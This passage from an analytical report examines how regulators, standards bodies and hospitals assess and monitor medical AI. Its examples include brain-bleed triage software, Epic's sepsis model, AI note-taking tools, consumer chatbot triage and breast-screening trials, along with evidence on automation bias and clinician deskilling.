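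Much of the assessment concerns data. A model can overfit, which means that it learns accidental features of its training examples and does badly on new ones. For example, if a model is trained to detect bleeds on scans, and most of the bleeds in the training set came from one emergency department's scanner, it may partly have learned to recognise the scanner. ISO calls for separate training and test data, and it advises makers to set a model's performance target at the start so that test results don't influence it. The people who assess the risks should include specialists in machine learning, IT security and usability, as well as people who know the clinical work.

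BSI, the British standards body, lists model drift, retraining and autonomy among the other topics. Drift is a loss of accuracy over time. For instance, if the hospitals buy new scanners and the software's sensitivity falls from 92% to 84%, it misses 80 bleeds a year instead of 40. Radiologists who find 85% of those 80 then miss 12. The software hasn't changed, so a maker that tests only after updates would not notice the drop.

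The guidance does not apply to devices that use large language models or other generative AI, so it would help the maker of the bleed software but not the maker of an assistant that reads patients' messages. The assistant's maker could still follow the general procedure in ISO 14971, but would have no specialised advice on hallucination or prompt injection.

### The FDA: similar devices, planned changes and decision support

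The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than a thousand AI-enabled devices. Most went through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that its product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. Since 2018, the FDA has had a category for software that prioritises scans. Under the FDA's definition, this software does not remove scans from the queue, and every patient's scan still gets the ordinary reading by default.

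Makers of AI software want to retrain it often, and a new application for every version would be slow. The FDA therefore accepts a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what their risks are. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that the maker can then release the changes covered by the plan without a new application for each one. The guidance they describe dates from August 2025, but the FDA had finalised an earlier version in December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*.

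Under such a plan, the company could retrain the bleed software on images from the new scanners and release it if sensitivity reached an agreed level. Extending the software to detect skull fractures would probably need a new application. The plan lets the company correct drift quickly, which is good for patients. But the hospitals need to know when a new version arrives so they can repeat at least some of their own tests.

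The FDA has taken longer to finalize its broader guidance on managing AI devices from design to retirement. Al-Faruque (2025) reported on the 67-page draft in January 2025 in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*. The guidance was still a draft in May 2026, according to *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026).

Some medical software is not legally a device at all. Congress exempted certain decision-support programs in 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency now interprets the exemption. A program must meet four conditions, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out:

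- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's history or a clinical guideline.
- It supports health professionals in preventing, diagnosing or treating an illness.
- The professional can review the basis of a recommendation and does not have to rely primarily on it.

The bleed software is a device because it analyses images. Mondaq's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* explains that a program that recommends an antibiotic from the patient's history may not be regulated, but the FDA treats it as a device if it also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection. The assistant that labels patients' messages as urgent or routine would probably be a device in the United States, because it advises clerks rather than health professionals.

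The FDA relaxed its interpretation in January 2026. The 2022 version required a program to offer more than one recommendation. The agency now does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate, although National Law Review notes that it hasn't explained how it will decide when that is the case. The FDA also considers time pressure mainly under the fourth condition, together with how automated the software is, because people in a hurry are more likely to follow a machine. Cooley objects that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single aerospace article from 2004. That is thin support for a rule, but the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 suggest that the effect is real.

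### Generative AI as a candidate for a medical licence

As of late 2026, the FDA has no specific rules for medical devices that use generative AI. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper the agency published on 18 August, states that it is neither draft nor final guidance.

In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) proposes that the FDA grade a device by how independently it acts, from informing to acting without supervision, and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Lenz compares the first scale to probability in ISO 14971 and the second to severity. The comparison works for severity, but independence is a poor measure of probability. The bleed software never acts alone, yet the number of undiscovered bleeds triples when its supervisors pay less attention.

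The FDA would also test such software somewhat as medical schools test doctors, first with standardised tests and then on real or simulated patients. In a shadow deployment, for example, the software processes real cases but staff do not see its answers. The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz is sceptical because the FDA has suggested this before but has been reluctant to do it in practice. She also says the paper doesn't explain how a maker should define a correct output when the same question can produce many different answers, and she thinks this should come before any discussion of tests.

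A device maker may also build on another company's model. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA asked who should be responsible for what in that case. The question matters because a maker cannot fully apply ISO 14971 to a model whose training data it has never seen and whose supplier may change it.

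The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that software for patients may need stricter controls than software for clinicians, because patients are less able to recognise errors.

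### "As far as possible" in the European Union

European device law requires makers to reduce risks "as far as possible". This sounds stricter than the British ALARP rule, and European authorities have taken the view that a maker may not refuse a safeguard because of its cost. For higher-risk devices, a notified body (a government-approved inspection company) checks the maker's work.

Taken literally, the requirement could never be fully met, because makers can almost always add one more check. The law therefore adds that reducing a risk must not worsen the balance of benefit and risk. Van Vroonhoven explains that makers can also stop reducing risk where recognised standards describe a state-of-the-art solution or local rules set a specific limit.

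The bleed software shows why the first of these qualifications is necessary, since reducing one risk as far as possible can increase another. The company could make the software more sensitive, so that it flagged 98% of bleeds and missed only ten. Suppose this raised the rate of false alarms from 5% to 20%. The software would then flag 2,390 scans, of which 490 showed a bleed. With about four false alarms for every real bleed, the flagged scans would form a long queue of their own, and radiologists would soon stop hurrying to read them.

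An end point based on existing standards works least well for the newest technology. Hallucination, for example, has no recognised solution that a maker could cite, and the new machine-learning guidance does not cover generative AI. A notified body therefore has to rely largely on its own judgement of what was possible.

### A safety officer on each side

The National Health Service (NHS) in England has two further standards for health software, whether or not it counts as a medical device. DCB0129 applies to the maker and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses the product. Both organisations must keep a hazard log, write a clinical safety case and appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician trained in risk management.

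This arrangement suits the bleed software because the company and the hospital control different parts of the risk. The company's log might list a radiologist reading every scan as the control for an overlooked bleed. The hospital's safety officer knows that only one radiologist works at night and that she reads unflagged scans last. The hospital's log can then record a limit on waiting time, the name of the person who checks it, and the risk that remains. ISO 14971 can't achieve this alone because it is mainly for manufacturers, who don't control hospital staffing.

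The second officer is useful only if they have enough time and the authority to refuse a product. A hospital can also copy the company's hazard log and file it as its own. Its safety case would then assume ideal conditions, such as a rested radiologist reading every scan promptly, instead of the hospital's actual conditions.

### Note-taking tools and general chatbots

Many hospitals now use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. Frier Levitt points out that the FDA's guidance on decision support does not directly address these tools or medical chatbots. Vendors usually present note-taking as clerical work, but if the tool leaves out an allergy or records "no chest pain" as "chest pain", the next doctor may treat the patient based on the error.

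Suppose a doctor sees 25 patients a day and one draft in a hundred contains an important mistake. She gets a faulty draft about every four working days. If she catches 80% of the mistakes, one gets into a patient's record about every 20 working days. In a hospital group with 500 such doctors, about 25 mistakes get into patients' records each day. Each doctor accepts her part of this risk by signing the notes, probably without thinking of it as a risk, but nobody accepts the total unless the hospital names a risk owner.

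NHS England's 2025 guidance is stricter on note-taking tools. It applies the two safety standards to them and treats products that use generative AI to summarise a consultation as likely medical devices.

General chatbots are harder to cover under device law, which depends mostly on what the maker intends. CITI Program notes that software offering medical recommendations to patients generally counts as a device in the United States. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot can say that medicine is not its intended use, even if it knows that many users ask about their symptoms. ISO 14971 would require the company to consider that use as foreseeable misuse, but only if the chatbot were a device. If it is not, the patient at home bears the risk, usually without knowing how large it is.

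Companies can also stay outside device review by describing a function as wellness advice. MedTech Dive reports that Dexcom added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024 to give users personal wellness recommendations, and that Dexcom said the feature needed no FDA submission before sale.

Models that hospitals build for themselves also fit the rules poorly. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, argues that Congress should create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He opposes both treating these models as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated.

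### Advice for the hospital that has to decide

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. The guidance covers AI tools whether or not the FDA regulates them. It recommends that hospitals have a governance body and written policies, tell patients about AI where appropriate, and protect their data. It also recommends that hospitals assess risk and bias, monitor the tools in use, train staff, and report safety incidents confidentially.

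The guidance is voluntary. It gives a hospital a reasonable list of duties to assign, but sets no level of risk at which the hospital should refuse a tool. A hospital could follow every item for the bleed software and still not know whether six undiscovered bleeds a year are too many.

*Risk reduction, not paralysis* (2026), by the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, advises healthcare organisations to define acceptable residual risk first, because staff told to "minimize risks" without an end point will block everything. It says a risk may be acceptable if the AI does the task better than a person or another technology. It also advises hospitals to decide whether the developer or the buyer should bear each risk, and says that merely ticking a box does not count as supervision.

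Two of the firm's arguments need more care. It compares AI with medical research, where ethics boards accept that some risk will remain. But people who join a trial normally consent, while the patients being scanned probably don't know that software is sorting them. The firm also suggests that extra risk might be justified if the AI is critical to a business function. That may be fair when the business bears the risk, but a patient with an undiscovered bleed gains little from more efficient billing.

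### Thin evidence, and patients who wait

Critics object that many devices reach hospitals with little clinical evidence. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024) examined 521 AI devices that the FDA had authorised and found no published clinical validation for 226 of them, or 43%. Only 22 had been tested in a randomised trial. In Europe, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2021) found peer-reviewed evidence of efficacy for only 36 of 100 radiology products on the market. A later survey by the same group found such evidence for about two-thirds of 173 products.

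A device without published studies may still be good, because makers also give regulators data that they never publish. But hospitals can't read those data, and even published studies often measure only accuracy. A study could establish the software's 92% sensitivity beyond doubt without showing whether two or six bleeds go undiscovered.

Supporters of faster approval reply that delay also harms patients. If the bleed software cuts undiscovered bleeds from 25 a year to 15, two more years of trials would leave 20 more bleeds undiscovered in these hospitals alone. This argument is strong if the device works, but the figure of 15 depends on the assumption that alarms make radiologists more careful, and only a study of radiologists using the software can test that.

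The hospitals can get some of the evidence without much delay by running the software in the background for three months. They would see about 125 bleeds. If the software flagged 115 of them, its true sensitivity would probably be between 86% and 96%. This test would expose a product that fails on their scanners without making any patient wait longer. It would not measure how much radiologists rely on the software, since they would not see the flags. The hospitals would have to switch the software on and have a second radiologist reread unflagged scans to measure that. One year would provide only about 40 bleeds that the software missed, which is too few to distinguish reliably between radiologists who find 95% of them and radiologists who find 85%, so several hospital groups would have to pool their results.

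## Healthcare: what fails in use, and how it is caught

Four American health systems have pooled their results in this way for software that warns of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill. Epic Systems, which supplies patient records software to many American hospitals, released the first version in 2018. The sepsis software gives every patient a risk score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes, so staff can start treatment early. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, although outsiders had hardly tested it.

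### A sepsis model that missed two-thirds of cases

In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays. The model missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Researchers often score such models by the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient who develops sepsis above a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and Epic's model scored 0.63, well below the company's own figures.

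*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results from other outside tests of the first version ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. One likely reason for the poor results is that the model treated an order for antibiotics as a sign of sepsis, so some of its warnings were about patients doctors were already treating.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits and stays. They set the alert threshold at each site so that the model flagged 60% of the sepsis cases it could score:

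| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that flags 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out because the model had no blood count in the first hour | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version did better at every site than the old one, which scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. But a hospital can't copy another's settings. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of its own 14, it would have flagged fewer than 60% of its cases, probably far fewer.

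The model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, and at Michigan 30 of every 100 sepsis patients met the criteria for sepsis before they had one. The model flagged 60% of the other 70, or 42 of every 100 sepsis patients. Staff also had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began in the next 12 hours.

Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if doctors eventually ordered cultures and antibiotics, so they did not count untreated sepsis as a miss. An alert can also look correct because it led a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics. They did not measure whether fewer patients died. As of August 2025, Epic said more than 100 organisations still used the original model.

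### Recalls and reports of injuries

Recalls are the best available measure of failure across the whole market. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database. Sixty of the devices accounted for 182 recalls, and 109 of those concerned errors in diagnosis or measurement.

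About 43% of the AI device recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all devices that took the same 510(k) route. Only 3.4% of the AI devices had a recall in their first year, though, and the comparison doesn't show that AI devices are twice as likely to fail. Many are also so new that their later recalls haven't happened yet, which raises the share of early ones.

Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 903 devices, 43 of which had a recall. Makers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. The gap was much smaller after adjustment for other differences, with a typical device having an estimated 4.9% risk of a recall within a year without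 a study and 3.7% with one. The uncertainty around both figures was several times larger than the gap between them, so the claim that clinical studies prevent recalls is plausible but weakly supported.

The most common problem in Ren and colleagues' data, reported for 12 of the 43 recalled devices, was that people did not use the device as the maker expected. A maker can't find this problem by testing accuracy in a laboratory.

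Injury reports are harder to interpret. Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, describes TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. TruDi had been on the market for about three years, with seven unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and one of an injury, when its maker added AI in 2021. After that, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, most allegedly because the system showed surgeons the wrong position for an instrument inside the patient's head. Two patients who had strokes are suing.

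TruDi's present owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence that the system or its AI caused any injury. The FDA warns that such reports often lack detail, may count one incident several times and cannot establish the cause. If surgeons used TruDi twelve times as often after 2021 as before, the rate of reports per operation would have hardly changed. The reports are a good reason to investigate TruDi, but they can't show that AI made it more dangerous.

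### Notes that contain things nobody said

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025) measured errors in AI-written notes. Doctors checked 12,999 sentences in 450 notes against the consultation transcripts. They found that 1.47% of the sentences were hallucinations, and that 44% of those could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The notes also left out 3.45% of what the transcripts contained, though most omissions were minor.

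An error rate of 1.47% per sentence adds up over a note of about 29 sentences. The figures come to 84 serious hallucinations in 450 notes, or nearly one for every five notes, far more than the one faulty draft in a hundred assumed in the earlier example. This rate is an average over 18 versions of the software's instructions, and the better versions led to far fewer errors. Several of the researchers worked for a company that sells note-taking software, so they had an interest in showing that it can improve.

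Hospitals should compare AI notes with doctors' own notes, which also contain mistakes, rather than with perfect notes. In an American survey from 2020, about 21% of 22,889 patients who had read their notes reported a mistake, and 42% of those considered it serious. Patients can be wrong about what is a mistake, and nobody has used this kind of survey to measure both AI notes and doctors' notes.

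### Chatbots that patients consult at home

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, in January 2026. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes the first independent safety test, which appeared in February. Doctors wrote 60 case descriptions, and the researchers varied each in 16 ways, collecting 960 answers from the chatbot. Three doctors independently decided how urgent each case was.

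The chatbot rated 52% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were and 65% of the non-urgent cases as more urgent, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. It did well on cases of intermediate urgency. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that it recognised classic emergencies such as strokes but underrated a dangerous complication of diabetes. When the description played down the symptoms, the odds of a shift to less urgent advice were 11.7 times as high, which would raise a 5% chance to about 38%.

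Digital Health Insights reports that in one case of early respiratory failure, the chatbot described the danger correctly but then advised the patient to wait. A hospital that checked only whether the explanation was medically sound would have approved that answer.

The test's 960 answers come from only 60 cases and from one product in its first weeks, and OpenAI has released several newer models since. The researchers also described each case completely, which real patients rarely do.

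Bean and colleagues (2026) examined that last point in a randomised study of 1,298 members of the public in Britain. Older models given the full case descriptions named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who used the same models to work through the cases did so less than 35% of the time, no better than a control group that used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. People left out important details or didn't take up the right suggestion. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* concludes that patients should not currently use public language models for diagnosis or triage. That advice is reasonable where people can phone a nurse, but it is less helpful to someone whose only alternative is a search engine, which did no better in the study.

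### Trials against care as it is

MASAI, the largest randomised trial of AI in breast screening, compared reading with AI to Sweden's usual practice, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two methods. In the AI group, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a 10.

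The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which appear between two rounds of screening, either because they are new or because the radiologists missed them. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is about 82 women against 93, a difference that chance alone could easily produce, though headlines called it a 12% reduction. The researchers set out to test whether the AI method was meaningfully worse, and the trial shows that it was not.

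The other results are better evidence of benefit. Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, against 73.8% with double reading, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Both methods gave a correct all-clear to 98.5% of women without cancer. In earlier results from the same trial, screening with AI took 44% less reading work and found 29% more cancers, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). Some of those extra cancers might never have harmed the women. Still, the double reading that Sweden trusted missed about a quarter of cancers, so rejecting the AI because it sometimes misses a cancer would have meant keeping a method that missed more.

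The evidence from Kenya is more mixed. Penda Health runs private clinics in Nairobi where clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, see most patients. Its tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to check an officer's notes during the visit and warn of likely mistakes. Michigan Public (2026) quotes an officer who says the tool led her to discover an infant's heart murmur that she would have missed on any other day. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), a study of 39,849 visits by Penda and OpenAI, reported that officers with the tool made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment.

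That study measured errors in decisions, not whether patients got better. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues measured patient outcomes in a 2025 randomised trial with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for the uneven spread of the two groups of officers across clinics, the estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial therefore did not establish a benefit for patients, but it makes a large harm unlikely.

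Reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events to the tool. By the rule of three, zero such events among about 4,700 patients is still consistent with a true rate of up to 1 in 1,600. Agweyu and colleagues rightly say that their result does not rule out rare harms. A trial that could detect modest changes in deaths and hospital admissions would need more than 100,000 patients.

Few devices have evidence even this good. An August 2026 paper is titled *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

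### When a doctor's check works

Makers and hospitals often respond to worries about errors by saying that a doctor checks the output. Several experiments have tested this safeguard by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice. In a 2023 German study, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong.

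| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group followed or partly followed the wrong suggestion more often than not. A hospital gets very little protection from checks done by its most junior doctors.

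Jabbour and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised experiment with 457 American hospital clinicians, who diagnosed patients with breathing problems from written cases and X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. An ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points. A deliberately biased model, which for example diagnosed heart failure whenever a patient was obese, lowered it by 11.3 points. Images showing which part of the X-ray the model had relied on did not significantly reduce this drop. By these figures, a tool still helps on average if it is that badly wrong in fewer than about one case in five. However, the patients in those cases are more likely to be misdiagnosed than they would be without AI, and they may all belong to the same group.

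Training doctors to use AI doesn't necessarily protect them from its errors. In a small randomised trial in Pakistan (Qazi and colleagues, 2025 preprint), all 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of instruction in using AI, including how to judge its answers. Those who saw language-model advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those who saw advice without errors.

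These experiments used written cases, so no patient could be harmed. Doctors may be more careful with real patients, but they may also be more tired and have less time.

In Kenya, the check failed in the opposite direction, as clinical officers often did not fully follow sound advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of AI Consult's most serious warnings and judged 918 safe and appropriate and 42 at least somewhat unsafe. The officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered 716 of those decisions unjustified. Because the officers could overrule the tool, patients were protected from the 42 unsafe warnings but lost much of the benefit of the good ones.

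A doctor's check reduces risk when she can see the original evidence, has time to look at it and can reject the advice without having to justify herself to a manager. It helps further if she forms an opinion before she sees the AI's, as a second reader of a mammogram can. The check is mostly a formality when a doctor signs 25 drafts from memory at the end of a clinic, or when the software shows a conclusion without the facts behind it. A radiologist who reads every scan can overrule the bleed software from the earlier example, but a clerk who sees only the label "routine" can't.

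Hospitals can measure how often doctors catch errors in draft notes before signing them. A hospital could change one important fact in each of 50 draft notes, mix them with unaltered ones, and restore the correct text before anything reaches a record. If doctors catch 40 of the errors, their true detection rate is probably between about 66% and 90%. If they catch only 12, their signature shouldn't count as much of a safeguard in the safety case.

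### Colonoscopists who had got used to AI

A safeguard can also weaken over time. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system, looking only at colonoscopies that doctors performed without it. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months afterwards.

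The obvious explanation is that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and searched less carefully without it. If so, six patients in every hundred would leave with an adenoma that the same doctors would have found a few months earlier.

Critics have a good alternative explanation, which is that the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, also lower than before, although the AI should have made up for any lost skill if that were the only cause. The patients may also have differed between the two periods, since the study did not randomize them. Three months is a short time for doctors who have done thousands of colonoscopies to lose a skill, though it is long enough for them to get out of the habit of paying close attention.

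The study is a serious warning, but it is not yet proof. A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for half a year and then have all of them work without it. Without waiting for that test, hospitals can, at almost no cost, compare each doctor's detection rate on days without AI.

### A good average and a neglected group

An acceptable average can hide much worse performance in one group of patients. The best-documented example is a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help from nurses. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) found that, among patients at the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. The program used predicted medical costs as a stand-in for future need. Black patients had cost less than White patients with the same illnesses, partly because they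 had received less care, so the program scored them as healthier.

The researchers retrained the model to predict active chronic conditions instead of costs, and the share of Black patients among the 3% with the highest scores rose from 14.1% to 26.7%. The patients in this top group then accounted for about 12% of all future costs, down from about 17%, so a health system that runs the programme to save money would have less to save. In a programme with 1,000 places, the change would also move 126 places from other patients to Black patients. This is fair because the patients who would lose places were less ill on average, but they would notice the loss.

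Not every audit finds such a gap. Wong and colleagues compared the new sepsis model's accuracy by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no large differences beyond those explained by the groups' sepsis rates. The model worked worst for patients who became septic before their blood count came back, a group that standard audits don't examine separately.

For many products, hospitals can't look up performance by patient group. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* reports that fewer than a third of the clinical studies behind these devices gave results by sex, and only a quarter dealt with age groups. Hospitals often have too few patients to measure it themselves. If a minority accounts for 25 of the 500 brain bleeds in the earlier example, a miss rate of 8% means two missed bleeds a year and a rate of 16% means four, which is too small a difference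 to tell the two rates apart in one year.

### How hospitals notice

Testing a model locally before launch is the easiest way to catch a failure, since a threshold that works in Atlanta may be useless in Michigan. Many hospitals skip this step. In a national survey that Nong and colleagues published in 2025, 61% of US hospitals that used predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had tested them for bias.

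Someone has to keep monitoring a clinical AI model after launch. This worked at the University of Michigan's hospital. In April 2020, its committee for clinical AI switched off the first Epic sepsis model because it was raising spurious alerts. The software was the same as before, but COVID-19 had changed the mix of patients. A rise in the number of alerts is easy to see, and the committee had the authority to act on it.

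Monitoring failed to catch a fault in the program that chose patients for extra help. The program predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, so a hospital that compared its predictions with actual costs would have found nothing wrong. No one found the fault until outside researchers compared the predictions with patients' illnesses. Health systems applied such programs to about 200 million Americans a year. Monitoring should therefore measure what patients need from a tool, even if the maker trained it to predict something else.

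Staff can catch problems that don't appear in the numbers. During the Kenyan trial, a configuration error gave some officers in the control group access to AI Consult. The team noticed the error quickly and corrected it, and only 45 visits were affected. Reports of failures still need follow-up. The FDA received at least 16 reports that Medtronic's heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. After reviewing them, the company concluded that its device had missed only one event and that some of the other reports came from problems displaying data. A nurse's report that says only "AI missed it" is of little use to investigators, who need to know the model version, what was on the screen and what the staff did next.

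Hospitals should decide in advance when they will withdraw a tool, because once it has been in use for a year, it is easy to find reasons to wait another month. Suppose a hospital reviews 100 sepsis alerts a month, and 20% are normally correct. It could suspend the tool whenever 12 or fewer are correct. If the tool's accuracy has not changed, this would happen by chance about once in 40 months. If its accuracy has halved, the hospital would have an 80% chance of noticing in the first month.

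While a model is suspended, staff can use the downtime procedures that hospitals already have for computer failures, such as paper charts, printed medication lists and runners who carry test results. Hospitals needed these procedures on 19 July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. Researchers later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they could examine. If a sepsis model is suspended, a nurse can check pulse, breathing and blood pressure against a printed score.

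That works if nurses still do it often enough to be quick. Robert Korom of Penda told TIME that "we probably wouldn't want our clinicians to be completely without" AI Consult. If the tool does prevent errors, his preference is sensible, but an outage at OpenAI is also now a clinical problem in Nairobi. Such clinics could have each officer work one shift a month without the tool, with a senior colleague reviewing the notes the same day. Colonoscopy centres could do the same with one list a week. Patients on those days would lose whatever benefit the AI brings, so a hospital should tell them and keep such days for routine cases.
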